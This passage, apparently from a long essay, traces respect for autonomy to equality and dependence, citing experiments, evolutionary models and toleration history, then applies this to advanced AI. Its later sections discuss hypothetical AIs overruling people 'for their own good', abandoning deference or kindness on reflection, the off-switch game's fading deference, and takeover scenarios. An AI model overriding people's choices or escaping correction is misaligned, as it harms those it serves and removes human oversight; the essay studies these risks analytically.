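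How much benevolent sexism counts against empathy depends on whether the man's warmth is real concern for the woman. Glick and Fiske thought that men tend to reward women who accept the traditional role and turn hostile towards those who don't. A man who stops caring about his wife when she takes a job was perhaps never very concerned with her welfare. Glick and Fiske trace benevolent sexism to men's power over women combined with their need for women as wives and mothers. If they are right, it counts even more strongly against the idea that mutual need produces respect, because men who depended on women still restricted them, affectionately, when they had the power to.

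Pet ownership is a purer case of power. Owners decide what a dog eats, when it goes out, and whether it ever mates, and many would also run into traffic to save it. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued in *Dominance and Affection* (1984) that such affection softens domination rather than opposing it, and that people make pets by combining the two.

Much of this control is compatible with respect, because a dog, like Groll's Carl, can't understand the risks, so someone has to decide for it. But people have also bred bulldogs for their looks, giving them faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. Peter Sandøe and colleagues (2017) surveyed Danish owners of small dogs and found that people could be strongly attached to breeds with serious inherited health problems. The owners cared about their dogs but had chosen them partly for features that made the dogs' lives harder.

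The way people treat cats suggests that custom matters at least as much as affection. Most British owners let their cats roam, and many think it cruel not to, while most American owners keep theirs indoors and many think it irresponsible to let them out. It seems unlikely that owners in one country love their cats more or understand them better. Cats have no more power in one country than in the other, so power can't explain the difference in their freedom.

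### Power and attention

Perhaps people who hold power stop noticing what others want. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of those who had written about having power, 33 per cent drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

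This became a well-known result, but the groups were small, and the difference between them amounted to about six people. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a project in which about 20 universities repeated ten published experiments, did not find the effect. Other studies have had mixed results. Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues (2009) found that people given power were sometimes better at reading others' feelings, especially if they had been encouraged to think of leadership as caring for people.

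Even if the original result were solid, it would be only loosely related to respect. Turning a letter around requires considering where someone else is standing, which a tyrant may do perfectly well. Readers of Sotala's essay raised the better-supported possibility that people bother less with the wishes of those whose cooperation they no longer need. The architects in Cologne didn't ignore the choosers' wishes, but they had been given a description of them and had little else to think about, whereas an employer with forty cleaners would have to find out what they wanted.

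### Habits formed among equals

People who think respect comes from rough equality can reply that people hold back out of habit, without working out afresh how to treat each person they meet. Most people learn this habit by living among others who can object, retaliate or leave, and they keep to it with a helpless stranger in a laboratory.

Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2011) showed with simulations how selection could favour this. The two possible mistakes are very unequal. Take the payoffs from the repeated game between the neighbours, where exploiting the man earns the woman 5, holding back earns 3, and a season after a breakdown earns 1. If they will never meet again, holding back costs her 2. If they will in fact be neighbours for ten seasons, exploiting him at the start leaves her with 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 instead of 30, a loss of 16. Let *p* be the probability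 that they will go on meeting. Holding back is better when

16*p* > 2(1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above one ninth. So she should treat him decently even if she is almost 90 per cent sure that he will be gone tomorrow. A disposition shaped by such odds would lead people to be kind to many strangers who could never repay them.

This explains a good deal about anonymous experiments, which last an hour and resemble nothing in our ancestors' lives, but less about relationships that go on for years. An Aka mother has plenty of time to learn that her two-year-old can't retaliate. If her restraint were a precaution against an uncertain future, it should fade as she becomes more certain.

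Habits of respect might persist when retaliation is impossible, but they don't always extend to the powerless. American slaveholders could be scrupulous about one another's property and honour, yet they did not show the same respect to the enslaved people they dealt with every day. A defender of the habit theory has to explain why the same upbringing produces restraint towards a stranger with $5 but not towards a field worker. The reason may well be that leaving the stranger's money alone cost little, while giving up forced labour would have been ruinously expensive. If so, the habit is a weak protection for anyone who is profitable to exploit.

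There is direct evidence that people form habits of cooperation with those who can retaliate and carry them over to those who can't. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. For some, each game was likely to continue for many rounds, so cooperation was in their interest. For others, games usually ended almost at once. After less than an hour, everyone played single games with strangers, including a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot retaliate. Those who had played the long games gave more.

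An earlier experiment tested whether decency is a habit by making people decide quickly. If decency is automatic and selfishness takes thought, people should be more generous when they have no time to think, and Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that they were. But when 21 laboratories repeated the experiment together in 2017, they found no overall difference in generosity between people who had to decide quickly and people who had to wait.

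Both lines of research concern money. Peysakhovich and Rand's design could test deference directly if the session ended with the Cologne menus instead of a gift. If people who had spent the hour with partners able to punish them then removed fewer of a stranger's options, while still advising against the same ones, that would be good evidence that restraint from meddling can begin as a habit among equals. If they gave more money but meddled as much as before, the habit would cover only generosity.

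It would also help to vary what people know about the weaker party. Someone acting from concern should respond to information about what that party wants, as many of the Cologne architects did, and should care more when the party has more at stake. Someone acting from habit should respond to whether the party resembles the people she learned the habit with, such as adults who talk back. The people who never removed an option, whatever they thought of the choice, are hard to classify by this standard. Their restraint looks like a rule, but they also took the trouble to warn a stranger against a bad bargain, which suggests concern.

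Studying long relationships would reveal more than any of these experiments. If a nurse has spent twenty years on a ward for advanced dementia, looking after people who can't complain, a habit that depends on consequences should weaken, while concern for the patients might not. Researchers could compare what new and experienced staff do in small matters when nobody is checking, such as whether they let a patient wear the cardigan she picked or put her in the one that is easier to button. They would have to account for the nurses who cared least, who may have left long before.

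## From useful restraint to a value held for its own sake

A nurse gains nothing by letting a patient with dementia wear the cardigan the patient had picked when nobody is checking. If she does it because the choice is the patient's, respect is an *internalised value* for her, one she pursues for its own sake even without the advantage that first favoured it. It is not obvious how such a value could last. If restraint spread because it benefited those who practised it, people who dropped it as soon as it stopped benefiting them should have done better still.

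### A conscience that shows

The economist Frank (1987) argues in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that purely self-interested people can lose out because others see what they are like. A blush may embarrass someone by giving away a lie, but people will trust a known blusher where they would not trust someone who lies with a straight face.

Suppose the weaker man by the lake catches three fish a day from his own shore. His stronger neighbour offers him a place on her bay, where he would catch six, in exchange for two of them. Once he has moved, he could not stop her from taking all six. If he expects her to do whatever gets her the most fish at the time, he will stay where he is and she will get nothing. If he can see that she would be too ashamed to rob him, he will move and she will get two fish a day. She is therefore better off with a conscience, even though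 it stops her from taking the other four. Shame would hold her back even on his last day there, when she would have no future fish to lose by robbing him.

A man who hates taking orders would also look for a neighbour who would hate giving them. So Frank's model can explain restraint towards someone powerless, as long as that person could choose his neighbours before he lost his power.

Visible emotion can also help the weaker side. If everyone knows that the weaker person is too proud to weigh the consequences, the stronger one will believe his threat to break off relations. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank began his book *Passions within Reason* with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The killers gained nothing from it, but few people would start a quarrel with a family willing to do that.

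A good actor could still win someone's trust and then betray it. Frank, in *Ruthless self interest is not a good business strategy*, asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with their address on it and $10,000 inside. Most people say they can think of someone outside the family who would certainly return it, usually an old friend. They can't have watched the friend pass such a test, so they must be judging character, but their certainty doesn't show that they judge it correctly.

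In 1993, Frank and two colleagues let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and found that the players could predict one another's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined that study with five others, three of them their own, in *We can see inside*. Across the six studies, the odds that players predicted cooperation were 2.2 times as high when the partner cooperated as when the partner defected (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). One of the six found no such ability.

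Other studies found weaker evidence that people can predict who will cooperate. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), students chatted without knowing that a game would follow, and could not reliably tell afterwards who would cheat. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024), 300 people in Spain judged cooperativeness from photographs correctly 50.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (Schniter and Shields, 2024) found that people predicted cooperation better than chance, but those who saw a photograph or a video did no better than those who knew only the player's gender.

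The fish example shows how accurately people must tell honest neighbours from fakes for Frank's mechanism to work. Let *h* be the chance that the man trusts an honest neighbour and *f* the chance that he trusts a fake. Honesty brings in an average of 2*h* fish a day and faking brings in 6*f*, so honesty does better only if *h* is more than three times *f*. Half an hour's talk would not be enough, because odds 2.2 times as high mean that *h* is at most 2.2 times *f*. If a fake could take only three fish, *h* would need to be only more than 1.5 times *f*. Frank's mechanism is therefore more believable for modest temptations, or among people who have known each other for years, though by then much of the trust comes from reputation.

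*Emotions as strategic signals* raises a more theoretical objection, arguing that Frank relies on Gauthier's idea that a rational person could adopt a disposition to keep agreements and then act on it even when they would gain by cheating. Critics have attacked that idea severely. The objection seems stronger against the claim that such a disposition is rational than against the claim that it evolved, since people do not choose which feelings they inherit.

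If people do look for sincerity, they have some reason to prefer a partner who does not calculate. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five experiments in which observers trusted helpers more if the helpers had not stopped to consider what they would give up by helping. A woman who works out every morning whether it is still worth leaving her neighbour alone would not reassure him much. He would prefer someone who treats the matter as settled, as Groll wanted Bob's doctor to do.

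A powerful person gains from respecting someone born under her control only if others are watching, because he never had the chance to choose whether to deal with her. Others may well watch, since how she treats someone who can't hit back is good evidence of her character. But they mainly want to know how she would treat them. A slaveholder's cruelty to an enslaved field worker did not necessarily make other slaveholders trust his word less.

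### When a taste for fairness spreads

The *indirect evolutionary approach*, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, is similar to Frank's idea but more formal. People in these models do what they prefer, but only material success determines which preferences spread. A preference can therefore spread even if it sometimes makes people act against their material interests, provided that it also changes how others treat them.

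Suppose two hunters have ten kilos of meat. One, chosen at random, offers the other a share in whole kilos, and if the other refuses, the meat rots while they argue. Easy-going hunters accept any offer, while fair-minded ones dislike a lopsided split so much that they refuse anything under four kilos. The hunter making the offer keeps as much as the other will let him.

| What the one making the offer knows | What he offers | Fair-minded hunter gets | Easy-going hunter gets |
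|---|---|---|---|
| **Which kind of hunter he is facing** | 4 to the fair-minded, 1 to the easy-going | 4 | 1 |
| **Only that fewer than a third are fair-minded** | 1 to everyone | 0 | 1 |
| **Only that more than a third are fair-minded** | 4 to everyone | 4 | 4 |

The one-third figure comes from comparing the two offers. If a proportion *p* of hunters is fair-minded, offering one kilo earns 9(1 − *p*) on average, and offering four always earns 6. The low offer is better when *p* is below one third.

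A taste for fairness spreads when hunters can recognise who has it, because even the first fair-minded hunter does better than everyone else. Without that recognition, a rare fair-minded hunter goes hungry and the taste dies out. If the taste were already common, it would bring no advantage, because everyone would get four kilos. Each time someone made a low offer by mistake, the fair-minded would lose a meal that the easy-going would have eaten, so their numbers would gradually fall towards the point where hunters gain by making low offers.

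However, Herold (2010) shows in *Carrot or Stick* that preferences for rewarding kindness and punishing hostility can both survive even when others can't see them, if people interact in separate groups and adjust their behavior to the group they are in. In the hunting example, fair-minded hunters would be in groups where over a third are fair-minded more often than other hunters would, and so would get good offers more often.

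The approach also limits how people in the models can behave. As *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out, these models usually assume that everyone plays a Nash equilibrium, in which each person does the best they can by their own preferences, given what the others do. A selfish hunter known to refuse low offers would do just as well as one who hated low offers. The model therefore gives people a reason to be predictable, which they can be without caring.

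### Two who can refuse and one who cannot

The fair-minded hunter minds getting too little, but he might not mind taking too much from someone who couldn't refuse. Güth and Napel (2005) tried to find out whether he would in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*. In their model, people dislike inequality to some degree, and others can see how much. Some encounters are ultimatum games and the rest are dictator games.

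If people can evolve a different attitude for each game, selection makes them share with those who can refuse an offer and give nothing to those who can't. The same happens if the dislike of having less than others and the dislike of having more can evolve separately. People then become very sensitive to having less and almost indifferent to having more.

Selection can favour generosity to the powerless only if people have one general attitude that they can't switch off. Even then, if each further bit of inequality bothers people less than the last, they give a quarter in ultimatum games, where the recipient can refuse, and nothing in dictator games, where the recipient can't, whatever the mix of the two. If each further bit bothers them more, dictators start to give once about 80 per cent of encounters are ultimatum games. By Güth and Napel's formula, they give a quarter when that proportion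 is 83 per cent and two fifths when it is 91 per cent.

Güth and Napel also added a third person, who receives a share but has no say. In the long run, the two who can refuse split everything equally and the third gets nothing. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, found similarly that when people could care about returning kindness as well as about equality, they evolved a strong preference for reciprocity and little interest in equality as such.

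Real people seem to fall between the extremes, since on average they give less, but not nothing, to someone who can't refuse. The 80 per cent threshold also fits the history of slavery rather well. Someone who deals mostly with equals might show the same restraint towards the one weak person they know, whereas a planter spent much of his day among people who could not refuse him anything. But this is only a resemblance, and these models are about dividing things. If the same logic applied to orders, selection would favour a visible hatred of taking them much more than a hatred of giving them.

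### Hume's two stages

Hume thought people could come to value a rule for its own sake without reading one another's faces. In the first stage of his account in the *Treatise*, people respect property for the same reason his two rowers keep time. In a small group, anyone can see that everyone gains by it. In a tribe or a nation, the harm done by one small theft is much harder to see, and people give in to temptation more often.

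Hume says people still notice when somebody else gives in to the temptation to act unjustly, because they are not tempted themselves. Even a distant injustice displeases them, since they share the victim's uneasiness through sympathy. They come to call such acts vicious, and then judge themselves by the same standard, partly because they sympathise with what others think of them. So self-interest is the original motive for justice, and sympathy with the public interest makes people approve of it. Hume concludes that anyone who cares about his character must make honesty "an inviolable law to himself".

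One of Hume's examples comes close to deference. A good man returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". The public loses in this case, but everyone gains from a rule that people follow without first judging the owner. A man who has internalised the rule hands over the money even though he could have put it to better use. Concern for the general good would not have made him do so here.

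In *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, Taylor (2015) reads Hume as holding that justice turns people's sympathy away from their family and friends and towards everyone the rules include. That helps strangers, but it does little for the weak creatures of the *Enquiry*, whom the rules leave out. Taylor allows that people could assign rights to such creatures, but someone else would have to protest when those rights were violated. When Hume writes that the general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose", he is explaining how people who blame others come to blame themselves, so it would be a stretch to read this as a prediction that the rule will reach the weak.

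### What parents can teach

Hume thought education played a large part in this. Parents see that honest people do better, so they teach their children from infancy to find dishonesty shameful, until the feeling is almost as firm as an instinct. Such teaching probably extends to cases where it isn't useful. Kaplow and Shavell (2007) assume that instilling guilt takes effort and that nobody can instil a different amount for every lie. Parents therefore have to attach guilt to lying in general, so the child feels guilty about harmless lies as well.

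Restraint in giving orders might work the same way. A four-year-old can learn "don't order people about" more easily than a rule that makes an exception when the other person is weak and friendless and nobody will find out. By the time she is old enough to spot the exception, she already feels bad about breaking the rule.

But some exceptions are easy to teach. A child soon learns that the rule does not apply to servants or slaves, because adults mark these people out by their clothes, names and work. If exceptions like these are easy to teach, then teaching the rule will protect a weak member of one's own group much better than it protects a group that is weak as a whole.

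In 1990, the economist Herbert Simon suggested why people are so teachable. Someone who readily accepts what others say learns which plants are poisonous and how to make a net. These lessons are so useful that teachable people benefit overall, even if the group also teaches them a few things that are bad for them personally. People could learn restraint this way even when it is bad for them, but they could learn obedience to chiefs in the same way.

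Children seem to learn how generous to be from the people around them. Bailey House and colleagues (2013) tested children in six societies, from foragers to city dwellers. When sharing meant giving something up, younger children behaved much alike in every society, but from middle childhood on, children behaved more like the adults of their own society. The experiment tested how children share food, so it does not show whether they learn to let others make mistakes.

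### Toleration as a truce

Religious toleration is a good test of whether restraint can outlast its usefulness, because persecutors often believed they were helping their victims. If heresy leads to hell, forcing a man into the right church does him a far greater favour than forcing him to farm. Augustine defended coercion with a line from one of Jesus's parables, "Compel them to come in."

In the usual story, Catholics and Protestants fought until neither could win, then agreed to put up with each other, and their descendants came to believe in toleration. *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism* calls tracing liberalism to these wars "virtually a cliché". Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* distinguishes a *modus vivendi*, or truce, from a principle that each side endorses for its own reasons. A truce depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies", such as an even balance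 of forces. Either side would drop it on becoming strong enough to win, while people who hold toleration as a principle would keep to it even then. Rawls thought a truce could grow into a principle as people who had lived under it for generations came to value the arrangement itself.

Not everyone thinks the second step is necessary. Ferrara quotes John Gray's contrast between people who tolerate other ways of life, trusting that these will eventually disappear, and people who value toleration as a condition of peace. Gray prefers the latter view, but it gives people a reason to tolerate only those who could disturb the peace.

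France is the best-known failure. In 1598, after more than thirty years of war, Henri IV issued the Edict of Nantes, which let Protestants worship in certain places and keep garrisons in many towns. Dees argues in *Establishing Toleration* that it never really worked, because the two sides relied on their trust in Henri's government and did not come to trust each other. Louis XIII took the Protestant stronghold of La Rochelle in 1628 and removed the Protestants' garrisons a year later, but let them go on worshipping. His son Louis XIV lodged soldiers in Protestant homes to make the families convert, and revoked the edict in 1685. Toleration had lasted 56 years after Protestants lost the power to fight for it, longer than a pure truce should have lasted, but a determined king could still end it.

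Poland restricted religious toleration in much the same way, but more slowly. In 1573, when many of the great nobles were Protestant, the nobility swore to keep the peace among the faiths. As Catholics regained their dominance, parliament expelled one Protestant sect in 1658, forbade Catholics to convert in 1668, and barred Protestants from becoming members in the 1730s.

Toleration lasted better in the German city of Augsburg. The peace of 1648 divided public offices equally between Catholics and Protestants, when Catholics were only about a third of the population. According to the historian Étienne François, Catholics became the majority during the eighteenth century, yet the equal division held until the Holy Roman Empire collapsed. Imperial law guaranteed the arrangement, and Protestant princes elsewhere had an interest in keeping it, so its survival doesn't by itself show that the Catholic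 majority respected it on principle.

England comes closer to what Rawls had in mind. Protestants outside the established church made up perhaps a twentieth of the population when an act of parliament allowed them to worship in 1689. They could not have won another civil war, but they kept this freedom and slowly gained others. They were also useful allies against Catholics, whom the act excluded. Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue in *Persecution and Toleration* (2019) that lasting religious freedom depended on a change in how states governed. Weak rulers needed the clergy's support and made separate deals with each religious group, which they could later break. Once states could tax and judge everyone by the same rules, rulers had less reason to care what people believed.

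Tolerance is hard to use as evidence of principle, because a country can also become tolerant through indifference. People who no longer fear for a neighbour's soul have no urge to interfere. The clearest cases of principled tolerance therefore involve devout people. Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island, thought the Quakers badly wrong and publicly argued against them for several days in 1672, but he opposed using force against them. Rhode Island refused when neighbouring colonies demanded in 1657 that it keep Quakers out. Its officials also gave a practical argument, that Quakers disliked the colony because nobody there would persecute them.

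In *Political Liberalism*, Forst sees the French Protestant Pierre Bayle as a forerunner of Rawls. Just after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, Bayle wrote a book against Augustine's use of the parable of the banquet to justify religious coercion. He argued that if the true church may use force, every church that believes itself true will claim the same right. So a rule for people who disagree about the truth can't depend on who is right. Bayle was an exile from the losing side, but his argument also applied to the winners, and some of them eventually accepted it.

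### From equals to everyone else

Respect for others' autonomy can extend beyond equals even if it arose among them. Concern for others may have begun with parents and infants, yet Batson's readers felt it for an injured dog. How far a value extends depends on what people came to care about, and their early experience may leave that open. A woman who has only lived among people who could object might have learned to let everyone make their own choices, or only those who can object. Her behavior would be the same either way until she met someone who couldn't object, like the man by the lake.

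Either rule could plausibly develop. The broader rule is simpler, so parents can teach it more easily. The narrower one brings more benefits to anyone who can tell the difference, and those benefits grow with her power. Power also removes some of the pressures that sustain a value. Hume thought people watched their own conduct partly because they cared about their reputation, but a ruler surrounded by flatterers may never hear that he has done wrong.

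Reflection can also weaken or strengthen her restraint. If she learns that it goes back to ancestors who feared feuds, she may decide that it doesn't apply to a man with no brothers to avenge him, and give it up. An artificial mind that could rewrite its own values might give it up at once. Or she may ask how she would want a much stronger neighbor to treat her, and find no good reason to deny the man without brothers the same restraint.

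Americans reached both kinds of conclusion about slavery. In 1776, the Quakers of Philadelphia decided to expel any member who would not free the people he owned, though the enslaved had no power to force that decision. In 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun, who had also thought hard about liberty, told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good" and that it had improved the enslaved.

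## Whether a mind that never depended on others would lack this respect

Calhoun and the Philadelphia Quakers had all grown up among people who could hit back, complain or take their business elsewhere. An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might never have needed anyone's help or feared anyone's anger. If people learned respect from such pressures, that suggests an argument about what an AI would be like:

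1. People came to defer to one another's choices because they were roughly equal in power or depended on one another.
2. No other process reliably produces deference.
3. An advanced AI would not come out of such a process.
4. So an advanced AI would lack deference by default, even if it were kind.

"By default" means unless someone managed to build this respect in. A machine without it might care a great deal about the man by the lake and still sink his boat for his own good. This differs from the usual worry about AI, which is that a very capable machine would not care about people at all.

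### How much equality explains

The evidence so far suggests that the claim about human history is perhaps half right. Fear and need explain fairly well why people leave one another's land alone, and a shared dislike of bosses may explain why they stop giving orders. But Aka parents let infants make decisions, and about a third of the Americans in Bartling's experiment let a stranger make a mistake even though he could neither help nor harm them. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, adds that caring for the young, the old and the ill played a fundamental role in human evolution, and that such care fits badly with "social contract" accounts of cooperation. So at least one major source of human concern for others is relationships between unequals.

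That source mostly produces care, though. People may have needed equality or dependence to get from care to deference, which would explain why affection for wives and pets so often came with control. Even if they did, someone might now produce deference another way, just as factories make insulin without a pancreas.

### Why kindness might not turn up by itself

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thinks human kindness is too peculiar to appear in a machine on its own. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he answers people who expect a young AI to learn kindness by growing up among others who reward it for playing nicely. These people point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, presumably because others notice and avoid them, as in Frank's account of conscience.

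Soares replies that kindness helped our ancestors by making it easier to form alliances, and that other traits could have served the same purpose. A creature could build up a record of honesty, let possible partners look inside its mind, or merge with them. Partners who could inspect an AI's workings would not need signals such as blushing to judge whether to trust it. This reply goes further than the four-step argument, since it implies that even a society of equal AIs that needed one another might manage without caring about one another's wishes.

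Niceness can also vary in many ways, such as how far to adopt another's goals, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to mind, and what separates tolerance from friendship. Soares thinks the human version reflects how our ancestors lived and their slow, energy-starved brains. A mind with a different version might be "nice" in a way nobody would recognise, or become corrupt in circumstances nobody knew to guard against.

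Deference also requires knowing whose business a decision is. The computer scientist Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that people could not have imagined and that do not fit human concepts well. Most people would agree that locking the boathouse is meddling. But it is hard to say whether an AI would be meddling if it made a remark at breakfast that it knew would lead the man to take up farming by spring. If the AI knows what every remark will lead to, it may be unable to talk to him without steering him.

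Soares's next example is empathy. People probably predict one another with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone's pain easily makes them feel something like pain. *I expected quite different argument for empathy* gives much the same explanation. An AI with a very different design might predict that a man will be miserable on a farm without feeling anything like misery. Soares accepts that an AI could have empathy, but thinks it depends on design details that we have no reason to expect in a machine.

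An AI that reflects on its conflicting goals will try to reconcile them, and a small difference in how it does so could lead to a very different result. Suppose it is kind only to people it can see. It might notice the inconsistency and become kind to everyone, or it might dismiss its kindness as a quirk and drop it. It might also decide that game theory is the right guide to dealing with others, and replace kindness with something else that wins allies equally well.

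One reader of the essay objected that a mind that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid changes it could see would remove that value. That seems right for a value the AI holds firmly when it starts reflecting. Deference to others' choices is probably easier to lose than kindness, because letting someone make an avoidable mistake looks like an inefficiency to remove to anyone comparing results.

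### Building it on purpose

Soares makes a good case against rerunning human evolution in a computer, but few people propose that. The accidents that gave people their social instincts did so by shaping the brain, so an engineer who understood the relevant parts of the brain could copy them without repeating the accidents. Byrnes made a version of this reply, but he warned against an exact copy because some instincts may work only in a human body that grows up in a human family. An engineer could adapt the instincts instead. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* describes one candidate, a drive that makes it pleasant to think of others getting what they want.

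In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models so that their internal activity for text about someone else became more like their activity for text about themselves. In a test where a burglar asks which room to go to, the share of deceptive answers from one small model fell from 74 per cent to 17 per cent. But most householders would want the model to lie to the burglar, so the result is a problem for anyone who wants AIs to respect people's wishes. A mind that treats others as itself would also be prone to Schwitzgebel's cherry pie mistake of assuming that others want what it wants.

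Other researchers have tried to build something like deference directly into an AI's goal. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2022), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained agents in simple simulated worlds to increase the number of situations another agent could reach, without knowing what that agent wanted. The helpers learned actions such as opening doors for it, and sometimes did better than agents trained explicitly to cooperate.

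However, a person can choose to have fewer options, as the man would if he sold his boat or sailed to another continent without the fare home. An agent that wanted him to have as many options as possible would stop him. Critics of similar proposals also worry that the easiest way to give a person more options might be to turn him into something far more capable, even if he no longer cared about fishing.

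Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) found a more elegant route in *The Off-Switch Game*. They showed that a machine which is unsure what a person wants, and treats the person's decisions as evidence, can have a reason to let the person overrule it. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a fishing trip would do the man good, worth 4, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do him harm, worth −6. Launching his boat is then worth

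0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0,

and locking the boathouse is also worth 0. If he always knows which kind of day it is, letting him decide is worth 2.4, because he goes out only on the good days. Even if he is wrong three times in ten, letting him decide is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 6 = 0.96.

This gives the AI a reason to leave the choice to him without any equality, fear or need. But suppose a better forecast makes it 95 per cent sure that the trip would harm him. Letting him decide is now worth

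0.05 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.95 × 0.3 × 6 = −1.57,

so the AI does better to lock the boathouse. It has been treating his wishes as Groll's doctor treated Bob's, as evidence about his good. The restraint fades as the AI comes to know better than he does, which is when he would most need it.

The claim that no other process produces deference is too strong if any kind of restraint counts as deference. It is more plausible for restraint that lasts even when the stronger party is sure the weaker one is wrong. An engineer could still give an AI a rule against overruling people, but would have to define overruling and hope the AI kept accepting the rule after reflecting on it.

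### A millionth for the powerless

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, disputed Soares's pessimism in a 2023 exchange. He thinks people give some weight to what weak creatures want. In his view, people would like cows to get what cows want, and would not be satisfied with a world full of pleasing cow-shaped objects. If people kill cows, he thinks they do so because they gain something. He guessed that people would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the wishes of such creatures.

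If an AI controlled the whole solar system, leaving people even a millionth of the Sun's light could matter a great deal. The Earth receives about half a billionth of that light, so the AI could leave people their sunlight by giving up far less than a millionth.

Humans are the only species of this kind yet observed, and they have some concern for the weak even though evolution did not specifically select for it. Christiano's opponents had listed around ten accidents that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others. Christiano thought a long list made kindness seem less of a fluke, since another mind would have accidents of its own. Natural selection would also be unlikely to remove a trait that uses so few resources. But Christiano conceded that an AI would lose its kindness if its developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness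 was a serious handicap. Christiano also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

We can't learn much from a single example about whether kindness is common or rare. Someone also pointed out in a later discussion that people spend far more on eating cows than on protecting them, so giving a millionth of one's concern to someone does them little good if other wishes outweigh it.

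Soares doubted that people respect the preferences of the weak in the sense Christiano needed. Soares might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. This preference is generous but meddling. Christiano replied that most people would ask the creatures they were trying to help, and would try something else if the creatures hated the plan. Soares answered that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive but warp them, which would be a small improvement as far as autonomy is concerned.

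In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka suspected that someone who thought hard enough about kindness would stop giving special weight to the beings who happen to exist, when so many better-off ones could exist in their place. Vladimir Nesov thought it was a mistake to begin with preferences, because that encourages people to look for ways to satisfy them better. He suggested beginning with non-interference and then asking which outside influences would be acceptable.

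Some evidence suggests that people leave the powerless alone, at least when they lose little by doing so. India forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose small population shoots arrows at visitors but poses no threat to the Indian state. After the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, the police gave up trying to recover his body and punished none of them. The policy is partly beneficence, since officials fear that visitors would bring disease, and the island holds nothing India badly needs. On nearby islands, the Jarawa live in a forest with a useful highway through it. The road stayed open even though India's Supreme Court ordered the section through their reserve closed in 2002.

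### People who could object

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, gave a reason in 2024 to expect an AI to care for people less well than a friend would. Ruthenis quotes a passage arguing that people learned to care for one another well through "thousands of years of culture and adversity and trial-and-error". On this view, a medieval person with unlimited power would probably make their loved ones miserable. People today do better because generations of people who were cared for badly complained and had enough power to make others listen. Ruthenis thinks AI training involves nothing comparable, so an AI would care about people the way people care about animals or cultures, which people feel free to redesign.

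Evidence from medicine supports this fairly well. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that 90 per cent of the American doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues reported that 97 per cent of doctors given the same questionnaire preferred to tell them. Doctors are unlikely to have become so much kinder in 18 years. By then, courts had begun to require informed consent and patients had organised to demand it. But cancer treatment had also improved, so doctors had better news to deliver. The change also protected patients who would never have sued, so people who push back can win respect for others who don't.

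Carlsmith also connects respect with power, saying of liberal values that "our hearts have, in fact, been shaped by power". Toleration and secure boundaries help people with different values but comparable power avoid fighting, which is partly why people came to value them for their own sake. In the future Yudkowsky imagines, Carlsmith notes, only hard power and ethics can make a boundary hold, so once people have lost the power, they have to rely on the AI's ethics.

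Carlsmith is less sure that this future will arrive all at once. Humans and AIs may have comparable power for some time, and treating AIs decently during that period could give them a reason to work with people. Carlsmith also thinks being nice to others includes giving their preferences some weight in their own right, and that weight would still matter after those others became weak.

A period of comparable power might therefore supply some of the pushback that Ruthenis thinks is missing, or it might produce only a truce. Toleration in France outlived the Protestants' fortresses by decades, but an AI that rewrote itself every few months might abandon a truce much sooner. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that companies and states serve people's interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces these, people could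 lose their influence without anyone attacking them.

### Human writing and human correction

An AI may come indirectly out of equality or dependence. Companies begin by training language models to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and the people who wrote it lived among others who could object. Children learn from adults to mind their own business, without having to fight a feud first, and a model might inherit respect in a similar way.

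A model trained on human writing would inherit more than respect for autonomy, because that writing includes Calhoun's speeches defending slavery as well as Quaker minutes opposing it. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue either, depending on how a passage begins. Writing is also better evidence of what people profess than of how they behave when nobody is looking.

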